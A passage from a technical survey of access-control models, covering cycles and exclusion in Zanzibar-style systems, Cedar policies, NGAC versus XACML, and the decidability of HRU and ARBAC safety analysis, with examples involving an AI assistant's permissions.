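folder:europe#parent@folder:refunds
doc:limits#parent@folder:europe
```

Dana's access moves down one level per round:

| Round | Viewers of Support | Viewers of Refunds | Viewers of Europe | Readers of `limits.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | none |
| 1 | Dana | none | none | none |
| 2 | Dana | Dana | none | none |
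| 3 | Dana | Dana | Dana | none |
| 4 | Dana | Dana | Dana | Dana |

Round 5 changes nothing, so the result of round 4 is the least fixpoint. To check a single request, Zanzibar works in the other direction, from the document up through its folders until it finds Dana.

Suppose someone mistakenly makes Europe the parent of Support, so that the three folders form a cycle. Without exclusion, the meaning is still clear because the least fixpoint still exists. A viewer of any one of the folders becomes a viewer of all three. But if Erik is a viewer of none of them, a search that does not record which folders it has visited will loop forever.

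### Exclusion inside a cycle

Exclusion can make the equations impossible to satisfy. AuthZed's *Cyclical Relationships and Traversal Limits*, part of the documentation for SpiceDB, gives an example in which a group's members are its direct members minus its banned users:

- Tom is a direct member of the second group.
- Members of the second group are direct members of the first group.
- The first group bans everyone in the banned group.
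- Members of the first group are direct members of the banned group.

Tom belongs to the first group exactly when he is not in the banned group, and to the banned group exactly when he is in the first group. He therefore belongs to the first group exactly when he does not. Applying the equations repeatedly never settles:

| Round | Tom in second group | Tom in first group | Tom in banned group |
|---|---|---|---|
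| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | no |

Round 6 is the same as round 2, so the cycle repeats. If two groups ban each other's members, the equations can instead have two solutions, as did the Datalog rules that made either Dana or Erik the approver.

Stratified negation would rule out these cases by forbidding any relation from depending on itself through an exclusion. Whether a program can check this from the schema alone depends on what the schema says about tuples. In the grammar Pang and colleagues give, any tuple can contain any userset, so a list of banned users could depend on any relation in the system. SpiceDB and OpenFGA schemas declare what each relation may contain. In AuthZed's example, "banned" accepts both individual users and members of groups, so a program can detect the possible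 circular dependency before anyone stores a tuple. If "banned" accepted only individual users, the same exclusion would be safe on any data, because nobody's ban could depend on group membership.

### How SpiceDB and OpenFGA handle cycles

SpiceDB accepts the schema in AuthZed's example and deals with cycles when it checks a request. It has no dedicated cycle detector. A search continues until it finds the user, rules the user out or exceeds a depth limit (50 steps by default) and returns an error. In the folder cycle above, the search finds Dana before it reaches the limit, so her request succeeds, but Erik's request produces an error instead of a "no". The policy enforcement point has to treat such errors as refusals.

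The same error occurs when folders are nested too deeply, so "at any depth" in R3 means any depth up to the limit. An administrator can raise the limit, but some limit is always necessary.

AuthZed says it does not track visited objects because of the paradox above and because tracking would require memory and network traffic. The paradox arises only when a cycle passes through an exclusion. For plain nested groups, an engine that stopped at each group it had already visited would still compute the least fixpoint.

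To prevent cycles, AuthZed recommends checking whether a parent group already has permission on a child group before adding the child's members to the parent. The check can fail if two administrators act at once. If one adds group A to group B while the other adds B to A, both checks pass because neither tuple exists yet. Zanzibar's protection against conflicting writes would not catch this either, because it uses a separate lock tuple for each object and the two writes concern different objects.

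OpenFGA checks more in advance. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev lists an error for models in which a relation's rewrite refers to itself through computed relationships, such as defining viewers as editors and editors as viewers. This error concerns only the schema. To handle cycles in the tuples, the code for OpenFGA's check algorithm keeps a set of visited paths and marks results that involved a cycle.

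A bug in OpenFGA shows why the mark matters. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-46331*, OpenFGA's cache stored results even when the engine had detected a cycle and the answer was therefore indeterminate. Suppose groups A and B contain each other and Erik is a direct member of A. While checking A, the engine explores B, returns to A and provisionally records that Erik is not in B. If it caches that answer, it will later refuse him access that depends on B, although he belongs to B through A. If B is a list of blocked users, the same wrong answer will give him access. A cache for hybrid logic can fail similarly if it reuses an answer outside the context in which it was correct.

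OpenFGA is starting to do more of its work when someone saves a model. Nix, in *OpenFGA's Move to Weighted Graph Resolution*, explains that the old algorithm relied on a fixed depth limit of 25, while the new one calculates in advance how complex each part of the model is to search. OpenFGA will reject models in which a recursive relation uses "and" or "but not", but will still allow recursion through unions. FGA's *What's New* (2026), the change log of a hosted version of OpenFGA, lists the rebuilt check algorithm under 18 June 2026. Nix writes that incompatible models can use the old algorithm for now, but gives no date for its removal.

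Nix says that cycles through either operator "cannot be resolved deterministically". The policy itself can cause this when the cycle goes through "but not". If the cycle goes only through "and", the problem must lie in the algorithm, because adding users to an intersected set never removes anyone from the result, so a least fixpoint exists. The new rule therefore rejects some policies whose meaning is clear.

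The post does not mention that the recommended repair for "but not" also changes some decisions. In the original model, a group's members are the people and groups added to it, but not those it blocks. Nix splits this into "member", which ignores blocks, and "allowed_member", which applies them once at the end. Nix says that existing tuples can stay as they are.

Suppose Erik is a direct member of Contractors, Contractors blocks him, and the members of Contractors belong to Staff. In the original model, Erik is not a member of Contractors, so he is not in Staff either. In the repaired model, he is a "member" of both groups, and since Staff does not block him, he is also an "allowed_member" of Staff, which gives him access he did not have before. An administrator who migrates this way needs to find blocks in nested groups and repeat them in the groups above them.

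### Does the graph have to be acyclic?

Ibrahim and Li write that "ReBAC schemas require the graph to be acyclic", which ensures "well-founded and deterministic evaluation". They rely on this to claim that checks will finish in their own system, which adds relations to an OpenFGA model.

The statement is too strong for SpiceDB and OpenFGA. AuthZed says that the permissions graph must be a tree, but in its demonstration SpiceDB imports two folders that are each other's parent and reports an error only when a later query reaches them. OpenFGA's schema check covers definitions, not tuples, and the caching bug could occur only with a cycle in a running system's tuples. Administrators therefore have to keep the graph acyclic, and a proof that assumes acyclicity needs a separate mechanism to enforce it.

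It is also stronger than necessary to define access. If the data has no cycles, every set H(o, r) has a definite value, even with exclusion, because an engine can compute each set after those it depends on. But unions and intersections also have a definite meaning on cyclic data, so only cycles through an exclusion can leave a set without a definite value.

### Questions about whole groups

An access check can also test whether a userset, not just a single user, holds a relation. OpenFGA's change of algorithm shows that this can mean either that everyone in the userset has access or that the stored tuples grant access to the userset by name.

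Suppose that folder F2 is the parent of document D1, and that a document's viewers include its parent's viewers. Everyone who can view F2 can then view D1, whatever the other tuples are. Nix reports that the old algorithm returned "yes" for the query whether the viewers of F2 are viewers of D1, but the new one returns "no" because no tuple lists the userset of F2's viewers as a viewer of D1. An auditor who reads the "no" as a statement about people would wrongly conclude that some viewers of F2 cannot view D1.

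When the relation uses "but not", the new algorithm returns an error for these questions because it would have to check every member of the userset for exclusions. Neither change affects checks for individual users. But under Tripunitara and Li's definition, the old and new versions are different access control schemes, because some queries have different answers in the same state.

### The rewrites as Datalog rules

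Pang and colleagues do not translate their language into Datalog, but a translation follows from the definitions of the operators. For nested groups and R3, it is

```
member(G, U) :- member_tuple(G, U).
member(G, U) :- member_userset(G, H), member(H, U).
viewer(F, U) :- viewer_tuple(F, U).
viewer(F, U) :- viewer_userset(F, G), member(G, U).
viewer(F, U) :- parent(F, P), viewer(P, U).
reader(D, U) :- parent(D, P), viewer(P, U).
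```

The first four rules come from "this" and the last two from tuple-to-userset. A computed userset becomes a rule such as viewer(D, U) :- editor(D, U). A union has one rule for each part, an intersection puts both parts in one rule body, and an exclusion adds "not". *Nungwi*, a proof-of-concept service listed on pkg.go.dev, similarly represents rewrites and tuples as logical terms.

The rules use only a small part of Datalog. Each rule is about one user, U, and moves at most one step from one object to another. The step must use stored tuples, because tuple-to-userset cannot follow a relation that other rules compute.

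Under these restrictions, a schema that uses only unions can express exactly the regular patterns of labels on paths from the object to the user, provided that every edge runs in the stored direction. This is because its relations behave like the states of a finite automaton. Tuple-to-userset follows an edge and may change the state, a computed userset changes the state without moving, and a stored user ends the path. To follow an edge backwards, an application has to store a second tuple for it.

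This covers a policy that Crampton and Sellwood's path conditions could not express without an extra edge label. A document can inherit viewers through any mixture of "parent", "linked_from" and "attached_to" tuples if the rewrite for viewer is

this ∪ from(parent, viewer) ∪ from(linked_from, viewer) ∪ from(attached_to, viewer).

But no rewrite can require two common friends. The bisimulation between the earlier graphs, in which Olga and Ravi share one friend or two, still applies because the people it relates have the same relations to Ravi in every round of the iteration. Tuple-to-userset checks only whether some friend has a certain relation to Ravi, so a second friend with the same relations to him makes no difference. The rewrites therefore have the same limitation as Fong's modal logic B, even though they are recursive.

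Another pattern outside the language is "requester and owner are equally far below the same manager". A path between them goes up some number of steps and then down the same number, and a fixed set of relations cannot remember an unlimited number. Datalog can climb from both people at once:

```
same_level(X, X) :- person(X).
same_level(X, Y) :- manager(X, P), manager(Y, Q), same_level(P, Q).
```

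### Conditions on tuples

R2 requires comparing a refund's amount with a limit. Rewrites cannot do this, but OpenFGA can attach a condition to a tuple. Ibrahim and Li describe a condition as a test that the engine evaluates during each check, using information supplied with the request. If the test fails, the engine treats the tuple as absent. SpiceDB calls its version a caveat.

For R2, a tuple could make Dana a "caller" of `issue_refund` under the condition

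amount ≤ limit and currency = order_currency.

The tuple stores the limit of 100, and the request supplies the other three values. A call for 40 euros succeeds on a euro order, where the tuple applies, but fails on a dollar order, where the evaluation ignores the tuple. Raising the limit to 150 changes one stored number and requires no new nodes in the graph.

The policy enforcement point must look up the order's currency itself. If the assistant could supply it, a mistaken or manipulated assistant could make any refund appear to match.

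Conditions leave the rest of the semantics unchanged. For a given request, the engine removes the tuples whose conditions fail and evaluates the rewrites on those that remain. If one tuple on the only path has a limit of 500 and another has a limit of 100, a refund must satisfy both and so cannot exceed 100. But no condition can use the sum of the limits, because the engine evaluates each condition using only its own tuple and the request.

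### Which state a check uses

The semantics so far defines the answer to a check on one set of tuples, but a system that replicates its data around the world must also choose which version of the tuples to use. Using an outdated version can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's readers and then asks Charlie to add new material. If the next check uses tuples from before the removal, Bob can read the new material, which he was not meant to see.

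Zanzibar evaluates each check on a single snapshot of its database. When a user saves new content, Zanzibar gives the application a token, called a zookie, that encodes a time later than all earlier changes to the access lists. The application stores the zookie with the content and sends it with later checks, which must use a snapshot at least that recent. Because Bob was removed before the new content was saved, every check on that content reflects his removal. This protection matters for Dana's assistant whenever someone restricts who can view a folder before adding confidential files.

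For deeply nested groups, Zanzibar also keeps a precomputed index called Leopard, which lists each group's subgroups at every depth. User U belongs to group G if a group that directly contains U is in G's list, which must include G itself so that the test finds direct members. This replaces a long search with one comparison of two lists, but a single changed tuple can cause tens of thousands of index updates. Moving a folder likewise caused many updates to stored ancestor attributes. Leopard prevents outdated answers by merging recent timestamped changes into the result of every query.

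### Cedar

*Formalization of security* (2026), a survey of machine-checked security proofs, notes that Cedar supports role-, attribute- and relationship-based access control. A Cedar policy is a set of independent "permit" and "forbid" rules. Each rule can restrict the principal (the requester), the action and the resource, and can add conditions on their attributes or the request's context. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. This is default deny with deny-overrides in the earlier classification.

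R1, R2 and R3 take one rule each:

```
permit (principal in Role::"support",
        action == Action::"lookup_order", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.cents <= 10000 &&
       context.currency == resource.currency };

permit (principal, action == Action::"read_doc", resource)
when { resource in principal.viewerOf };
```

In the last rule, the entity attribute viewerOf is the set of folders that Dana is a viewer of. The operator "in" is true if the resource is one of those folders or lies below one at any depth in the entity hierarchy. Each entity lists its parents, and cycles are not allowed, so Ibrahim and Li's statement about acyclic graphs is more accurate for Cedar than for the systems they describe.

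The operator "in" is Cedar's only form of recursion. Policy authors cannot define recursive relations, and a chain of attributes such as `resource.owner.manager` has a fixed length. For example, a system might let read access be inherited through both "contains" and "links" edges, but delete access only through "contains". A Zanzibar schema can define two relations that follow different edges. Cedar's hierarchy does not label its edges, so if it includes both kinds, "in" follows both. The application would have to supply one of the two sets of ancestors as an attribute.

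Cedar conditions can contain "not", so forbid rules do not increase the range of policies Cedar can express. They are useful when policies are combined, because no permit rule that another team adds later can allow what a security team has forbidden. Cedar can easily express R4, which the deny-overrides model could not express with only positive conditions.

Cedar skips any rule that causes an error during evaluation, for example by reading an attribute that the document lacks. Skipping a forbid rule can let a request through, whereas skipping a permit rule can only cause a refusal. Cedar's validator can catch such errors before deployment by checking rules against a schema of entity types and attributes.

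Cedar's developers wrote an executable model of the language in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and proved, for example, that forbid rules override permit rules. The engine that applications use is a separate program written in Rust. The developers generate random policies, data and requests, run both programs on them and investigate any difference. This differential testing can reveal errors like OpenFGA's caching bug, in which an optimisation changed an answer, but it does not prove that the Rust program is correct on every input.

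The lack of user-defined recursion also makes Cedar policies easier to analyse before use. A symbolic compiler translates them into formulas for a solver, which can search for a request that one version of a policy allows and another refuses. An engineer who rewrites R2 could use this to check, across all amounts and orders, whether the new rule permits any refund that the old one refused.

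## Next Generation Access Control compared with XACML

XACML and Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) are two general standards for attribute-based access control. XACML, the OASIS language, expresses a policy as rules with conditions, while NGAC has no rule language and stores the policy as relations in a graph. The difference is similar to that between Cedar, whose policies are formulas over attributes, and Zanzibar, which keeps most of its policy in stored tuples. NGAC grew out of the Policy Machine, a NIST project that began in 2003 and that Ferraiolo, Atluri and Gavrila (2010) describe in *The Policy Machine*. The main comparison of the two standards, also from NIST, is *A Comparison of Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Standards* (Ferraiolo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2016).

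### How NGAC derives a privilege

NGAC controls what users, and the processes that run on their behalf, may do to objects. It treats every attribute as a container. A user attribute can be a role or a team, and an object attribute can be a folder or a classification. A policy class is a top-level container for everything that belongs to one policy. Four relations connect these elements:

- An **assignment** x → y puts x inside y. Assignments can form chains but not cycles.
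- An **association** (ua, ars, at) gives the users in user attribute ua the access rights in the set ars over everything in at.
- A **prohibition** takes rights away from a user, from everyone in a user attribute, or from a single process. It can cover a container or everything outside it.
- An **obligation** has the form "when event, do response". After an operation that matches the event succeeds, NGAC makes the changes to the graph that the response lists.

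Write x →⁺ y for a chain of one or more assignments and x →* y for a chain of zero or more. User u then has right r on object o if and only if, for every policy class pc with o →⁺ pc, there is an association (ua, ars, at) such that

u →⁺ ua, o →* at, at →⁺ pc and r ∈ ars.

NGAC grants a request if the user has every right the request needs and no prohibition applies to the user or the process. The standard requires every object attribute to belong to at least one policy class. Otherwise, the condition on rights would hold trivially for an object in no class, and everyone would have access to it.

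Suppose that Dana and Erik are both in the support team, but only Dana has clearance for confidential files. The graph has two policy classes, Folders and Secrecy. (It omits the policy classes of user attributes, which do not affect privileges.)

```
dana → support_team      erik → support_team      dana → cleared
limits.txt → refunds → support_folder → Folders
limits.txt → confidential → Secrecy
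faq.txt → support_folder
(support_team, {read}, support_folder)
(cleared, {read}, confidential)
```

| Request | Association in Folders | Association in Secrecy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana reads `limits.txt` | support_team | cleared | allow |
| Erik reads `limits.txt` | support_team | none | refuse |
| Erik reads `faq.txt` | support_team | not needed, as the file is outside this class | allow |

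The Folders class expresses R3, because an association with a folder covers documents at any depth below it.

Erik could read `limits.txt` until someone assigned it to "confidential". A new assignment can therefore remove access, so NGAC is not monotone even without prohibitions. A Datalog translation needs negation to express the condition that no policy class containing the object lacks a suitable association.

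### The same policy in XACML

An XACML rule has a target, an optional condition and an effect, which is Permit or Deny. The target is a simple test of whether the rule is relevant, and the condition can compare attributes or compute with them. A policy groups rules, and a policy set groups policies. Policies and policy sets each have a target and a combining algorithm, such as deny-overrides or first-applicable. The result is NotApplicable if no target matches and Indeterminate if an evaluation fails. The only-one-applicable algorithm also returns Indeterminate when more than one policy applies.

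The policy for Dana and Erik becomes a policy set that combines two policies by deny-overrides:

- **Folders** applies to all read requests. It permits access if the document's ancestor folders include one that the user may view, and otherwise denies it.
- **Secrecy** applies only to documents labelled confidential. It permits access if the user has clearance, and otherwise denies it.

When Erik asks for `limits.txt`, Folders returns Permit and Secrecy returns Deny, so the result is Deny. For `faq.txt`, Secrecy returns NotApplicable, so the result is the Permit from Folders. XACML rules have no recursion, so another program has to supply each document's ancestors.

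The Indeterminate result is useful when a label is missing. An XACML policy can require an attribute to be present, so that the target of Secrecy fails to evaluate on an unlabelled document. XACML 3.0 then takes into account the result that the rules in Secrecy would have given. They would have permitted Dana's request, so it succeeds, but they would have denied Erik's, so his result is Indeterminate and the enforcement point should refuse it. In NGAC, an unlabelled document is outside the "confidential" container, and Erik can read it. Requiring a label would also help with R4, provided ordinary messages carry an explicit "no customer data" label.

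The interaction of rules and defaults is easy to get wrong, as Ferraiolo and colleagues do in their example. Their hospital policy should let doctors read and write records in their own ward, let interns read them, and give doctors access to critical patients' records in any ward. It uses permit-overrides with two deny rules and one permit rule, which covers only critical patients. No rule permits a doctor to read a non-critical patient's record in the doctor's own ward, although the accompanying list of allowed accesses includes this. The policy needs another permit rule for records in the user's own ward, which applies if the user is a doctor or the requested action is a read. With that rule added, the deny rules do not affect who gets access.

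Mejri and Yahyaoui (2016), in *A Rewriting System for the Assessment of XACML Policies Similarity*, object that XACML has no formal semantics, and translate part of version 3.0 into a formal language. In their example, a rule is meant to stop Alice and Bob from writing to a file. The formula joins the two names with "or", but the XML puts them in an element that means "and", so the rule applies to neither person, and the next rule permits Alice to write.

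### R5 as an obligation

R5 forbids outside email once a session has read a confidential document. Suppose that the assistant's session is one NGAC process, and that the container "internal" holds all mailboxes inside the company. The obligation is

when process p performs (read, o) where o →⁺ confidential, do create p_deny(p, {send}, ¬internal).

The prohibition p_deny stops process p from sending to anything outside "internal". A session could then go as follows:

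1. The assistant emails a customer. No prohibition exists, so NGAC allows it.
2. The assistant reads `limits.txt`. The read succeeds, and the obligation creates the prohibition.
3. The assistant tries to email the customer again, and NGAC refuses.
4. The assistant emails a colleague, which NGAC still allows.

This adapts an example from *The Policy Machine* in which a process that has read a medical record can no longer write outside the medical records. The protection fails if every tool call starts a new process, because the prohibition then does not carry over from the read to the email. A prohibition on Dana would carry over, but it would also stop the emails she writes without the assistant, and would last until someone deleted it.

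One process could also read the document and pass the text to another through the clipboard. *The Policy Machine* prevents this with a second obligation, which puts the clipboard in the same containers as whatever someone copies to it, so a process that reads the clipboard triggers the first obligation. Memory shared between AI agents would need the same kind of obligation.

In the architecture that Ferraiolo and colleagues describe, the enforcement point reports an event only after the operation has succeeded. If the assistant receives the document before the prohibition exists, an email it sends in parallel could get through. To prevent this, the implementation has to hold back either the document or further requests until the response to the event is complete.

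An XACML rule can deny outside email while a session flag is on, but XACML does not specify how a read sets the flag. Its decision point is stateless, and an XACML "obligation" is an instruction to the enforcement point, such as to log an access or notify a manager. To enforce R5, an XACML deployment needs three things from outside the standard:

- a store for the session's flag
- code that sets the flag before releasing a confidential document
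- code that looks up the flag for every email request

It must also avoid reusing old decisions. Ferraiolo and colleagues list caching decisions as a way to speed up XACML, but a Permit cached before the read would allow the next email.

They conclude that NGAC can express some history-based policies that XACML cannot. This holds if the comparison includes each standard's own rules for changing state, as Tripunitara and Li's definition of a scheme requires. Under the looser implementation paradigm, XACML and the surrounding code can together enforce R5.

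Obligations can also enforce separation of duty. When someone requests a refund, an obligation can create a prohibition that stops that user from approving it. The prohibition applies whatever roles or sessions the user has, whereas a static RBAC constraint on the "requester" and "approver" roles fails if an administrator gives the approval permission to a third role.

### Comparisons that NGAC cannot make

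NGAC's containers have no numerical values, and its decisions do not use environment attributes such as the time. XACML can express R2 in one permit rule, but NGAC needs another program to compare the amounts and currencies and then put each refund in the right container. The same was true when roles encoded attributes.

R4 raises a different problem because, when a request involves several elements, NGAC checks the rights on each one separately. Suppose that sending an email requires the right "send" on the message and the right "deliver" on the recipient's domain. R4 lets the assistant send customer data to an approved domain, so the assistant needs "send" on messages with customer data. R4 also lets it send ordinary messages to an unapproved domain, so it needs "deliver" on that domain. Together, these rights let it send customer data to the unapproved domain.

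No set of associations and prohibitions avoids this. An obligation could block unapproved domains once the assistant puts customer data in a message, but it would also block the assistant's ordinary messages to those domains until something removed the prohibition. The application could instead create and classify an object for each pair of message and domain. An XACML condition can test the message and the domain together.

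### NIST's comparison

Ferraiolo and colleagues compare NGAC and XACML on five criteria. They disclose that David Ferraiolo belongs to the NGAC working group. They also say that independent reviewers checked the text to limit bias.

| Criterion | XACML | NGAC | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from applications | Each operating environment needs its own enforcement point | One generic enforcement point can serve many applications | Argument from the architectures |
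| Policies supported | Better at comparing values and using the environment | Better at owner-granted access, history and preventing leaks | Worked examples |
| Decision cost | Grows with the number of policies and rules | Linear in the part of the graph relevant to the user | Measurements for XACML, an algorithm for NGAC |
| Administration | Delegates some policy writing, but leaves attributes to other systems | Controls changes to policies and attributes like any other access | Argument and examples |
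| Listing existing access | As hard as propositional satisfiability | Linear in the part of the graph relevant to the user | Results from earlier papers |

The evidence on decision time does not show that NGAC's graphs are inherently faster than XACML's rules. Ferraiolo and colleagues cite studies in which loading policies was the slowest part of XACML evaluation, especially with more than 100 policies. NGAC's reference implementation avoids this delay by keeping everything in memory, but an XACML engine could do the same. If the conditions are simple comparisons, testing every XACML rule once also takes linear time. Ferraiolo and colleagues know of no formal analysis of XACML's decision time and report no test of both systems on the same workload.

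The case for NGAC is stronger on administration. In NGAC, assigning a file to a folder requires one right over the file and another over the folder, and an administrator gets these rights through associations. NGAC can therefore control who adds people to the support team in the same way it controls who reads a document.

XACML has an optional delegation mechanism. In the NIST example, a trusted policy lets John delegate the right to grant doctors access to medical records. John passes this authority to Jessica, who writes a policy that lets Carol read the records. When Carol makes a request, the engine traces Jessica's policy back to the trusted one and accepts it. It ignores a similar policy from Jeff because it can't trace that policy back to a trusted one. The mechanism controls who may create policies, but not who may modify them or change users' attributes. An analysis of whether a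 contractor could ever call `lookup_order` would therefore also need the rules of the systems that control those changes.

The claim about listing access needs qualifying, because satisfiability is the right comparison only for the question of whether any possible combination of attribute values would satisfy a policy. To list which of 1,000 existing documents Dana can read now, an XACML engine can evaluate 1,000 requests, which repeats work that NGAC does in one search but does not take exponential time. NGAC's easier searches also require it to store more relations. In the hospital example, each new ward needs further associations in NGAC, while the XACML rules stay the same.

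Ferraiolo and colleagues argue that XACML cannot prevent many leaks because it does not separate a process's capabilities from its user's. However, XACML does have subject categories for intermediaries and for the code behind a request, so a policy can distinguish Dana from her software assistant. It has no built-in way to restrict the assistant after it reads data. An NGAC process starts with all of its user's attributes, so to give the assistant fewer rights than Dana from the start, an administrator could register it as a separate user.

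### Attributes or relationships

The NGAC standard, *Information Technology* (INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, 2020), calls NGAC's construction attribute-based. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) also treats NGAC as an example of ABAC, but defines access as the existence of a path in a graph. Its model leaves out policy classes, so one path through one association is enough to grant access. In the example above, that would let Erik read `limits.txt`, so the paper's results do not automatically apply to NGAC with its full privilege rule.

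Within one policy class, an NGAC privilege is a path condition, and in this respect NGAC is relationship-based. The path follows assignments from the user to a user attribute, crosses an association, and follows assignments backwards to the object.

NGAC computes every decision with the same path pattern, and policy authors cannot write their own, such as a rule that follows "friend" edges twice or one that follows "contains" edges but not "links". To share photos with friends of Alice's friends, an administrator has to maintain a container of those people, much like a composite attribute. NGAC therefore makes decisions in a relationship-based way, but its policy authors work with attributes. It most resembles ABAC with entity attributes, since administrators can create new containers at any time.

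### The current standard and recent work

The current edition of the NGAC standard is INCITS 565-2020 (R2025), reaffirmed in 2025. It replaces three separate standards that, according to INCITS, had become repetitive and inconsistent. NIST's comparison predates this edition and used version 1.6 of the reference implementation.

Recent projects try to make NGAC graphs easier to write and analyse. *Text2NGAC* (2026) and *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) use language models to turn written policies into NGAC relations. *Text2NGAC* checks the result with altered policies, while the other system translates the relations back into natural language.

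*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) builds on NGAC to analyse privileges across several cloud providers. It gives the time complexity of detection in a standard NGAC graph as O(n²), which seems to conflict with NIST's linear bound. The two bounds may apply to different problems, because a linear search for each of n users takes quadratic time in total if the number of edges grows in proportion to n.

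NIST is also considering NGAC for AI agents. In 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until April. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project could use attribute-based systems such as NGAC to enforce policies on agents in companies.

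## Decidability and complexity of safety analysis

In NGAC, the right to change the graph comes from the graph itself, so one administrator's change can give another administrator new powers. The safety problem is to decide whether any sequence of permitted changes could end with a given user having a given access. This is usually harder when the rules for change are more expressive, and for some sets of rules no algorithm can decide it. The difficulty depends largely on whether the rules allow new entities to be created without limit and linked to each other.

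### Safety in the access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, defined the safety problem for the HRU scheme, whose commands test for rights in an access matrix and then change it. Each operation in a command can enter or delete one right, or create or destroy one subject or object. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

```
command confer_read(owner, friend, file)
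  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell of the access matrix that did not already contain it. A start state is unsafe for the right if some sequence of commands leads to a leak. This definition also counts ordinary sharing as a leak, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before analysing safety. For example, if Dana plans to share a file with Erik, removing her from the matrix lets her check whether Erik could then pass the right on without her.

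### A Turing machine in the matrix

No algorithm can decide safety for every HRU system. Harrison and colleagues proved this using Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. The proof turns each machine into an HRU system that leaks a particular right exactly when the machine enters that state.

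Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject has the right "own" over the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject under the machine's head also has a right for the machine's current state, and "end" marks the last cell. If the tape reads W X Y Z and the machine is in state q at the second cell, the matrix is

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
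|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that when the machine reads X in state q, it writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command is

```
command move_left(s, t)
  if own in (s, t) and q in (t, t) and X in (t, t)
  then delete q from (t, t)
       delete X from (t, t)
       enter p into (s, s)
       enter Y into (t, t)
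```

When s is s₁ and t is s₂, this leaves s₁ with W and p, and s₂ with Y. Moves to the right work the same way, except at the end of the tape, where the command creates a new subject, gives it the blank symbol and the "end" mark, and makes the previous last subject its owner.

At most one command applies at any time, so the HRU system simulates the machine step by step. An algorithm for safety would therefore also determine whether the machine enters its final state, which is undecidable. The same argument works for one fixed set of commands that simulates a universal Turing machine, so safety remains undecidable even if each system can have its own algorithm. It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe.

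### Restrictions on commands

Without commands that create subjects or objects, the matrix cannot grow, and a program can in principle search every reachable state. With 10 subjects, 20 objects and 3 rights, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues prove that the safety problem is PSPACE-complete in this case, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

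Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. Such a command cannot create an object and enter rights to it in the same step, so new objects start out indistinguishable. A leak therefore never requires many of them, which limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right. Deciding safety is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input, but takes polynomial time for any fixed set of commands. Few real systems meet this restriction, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

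Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, find an error in the proof for one-operation commands: it ignores deletions. Suppose Dana can read a file and the system has only two commands, one that removes this right and one that restores it. The second command causes a leak, but only after the first has run. Tripunitara and Li repair the proof, so the complexity stays the same. They also question the definition of a leak, because Dana ends up with nothing she lacked at the start. They prefer to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it in the start state. That question is also undecidable for HRU systems.

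Safety remains undecidable even when deletion is banned, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. A system can still simulate a Turing machine by creating a new row of subjects for each step of the computation instead of overwriting the tape.

### Three roles and four harmless rules

URA97 has two kinds of rule. An assignment rule lets an administrative role add users to certain roles if their current roles meet a condition. A revocation rule lets an administrative role remove users from certain roles, without any condition.

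Suppose that a company has the roles Contractor, Trainee and Support, and wants no contractor to be able to call `lookup_order`. It has four rules:

1. Human resources may add anyone who is not a contractor to Trainee.
2. A team lead may add any trainee to Support.
3. The vendor manager may remove anyone from Contractor.
4. The vendor manager may add anyone to Contractor.

| Change | Erik's roles afterwards |
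|---|---|
| Start | Contractor |
| The vendor manager removes him from Contractor | none |
| Human resources adds him to Trainee | Trainee |
| A team lead adds him to Support | Trainee, Support |
| The vendor manager adds him to Contractor again | Trainee, Support, Contractor |

Erik is now a contractor who can call `lookup_order`. The first rule checks that he is not a contractor when he joins Trainee, but no rule checks again later. A constraint that nobody may hold both Contractor and Support would block the last step.

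In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues let an analyst specify which users to trust not to start changes. If the analyst trusts the vendor manager, and nobody else has the manager's powers, Erik can never leave Contractor and so never reaches Support. In their own example, a bank employee cannot be both a cashier and a loan officer, and both roles include the employee role. Carl, a cashier, can become a loan officer only if three administrators cooperate. The first removes him from Cashier, which also ends his membership of Employee; the second makes him an employee again; and the third makes him a loan officer.

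### How hard role reachability is

Jha and colleagues prove that deciding whether a user can ever join a given role under URA97 is PSPACE-complete. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues (2011) reach the same result for ARBAC and connect it to planning problems in artificial intelligence, where the question is also whether some sequence of actions, each with its own preconditions, leads to a goal.

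With n roles, a user can have up to 2ⁿ different sets of roles, and the shortest sequence of role changes that reaches the goal can be exponentially long. If nobody can revoke roles, a user joins each role at most once, so a sequence has at most n steps. Deciding whether the user can reach the goal is still NP-complete, because joining one role can rule out another and the analysis has to find choices that lead to the goal.

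The analysis is easy if there are no constraints and no condition contains "not". Removing a role then never helps the user, so an algorithm can keep adding every role the rules permit until nothing changes, which takes linear time with a suitable encoding. The analysis is also easy if there are constraints and revocation but no conditions on assignment. In that case, the algorithm removes the user from every role it can and then checks whether the user can join the desired one. Jha and colleagues note that Oracle's database falls into this class.

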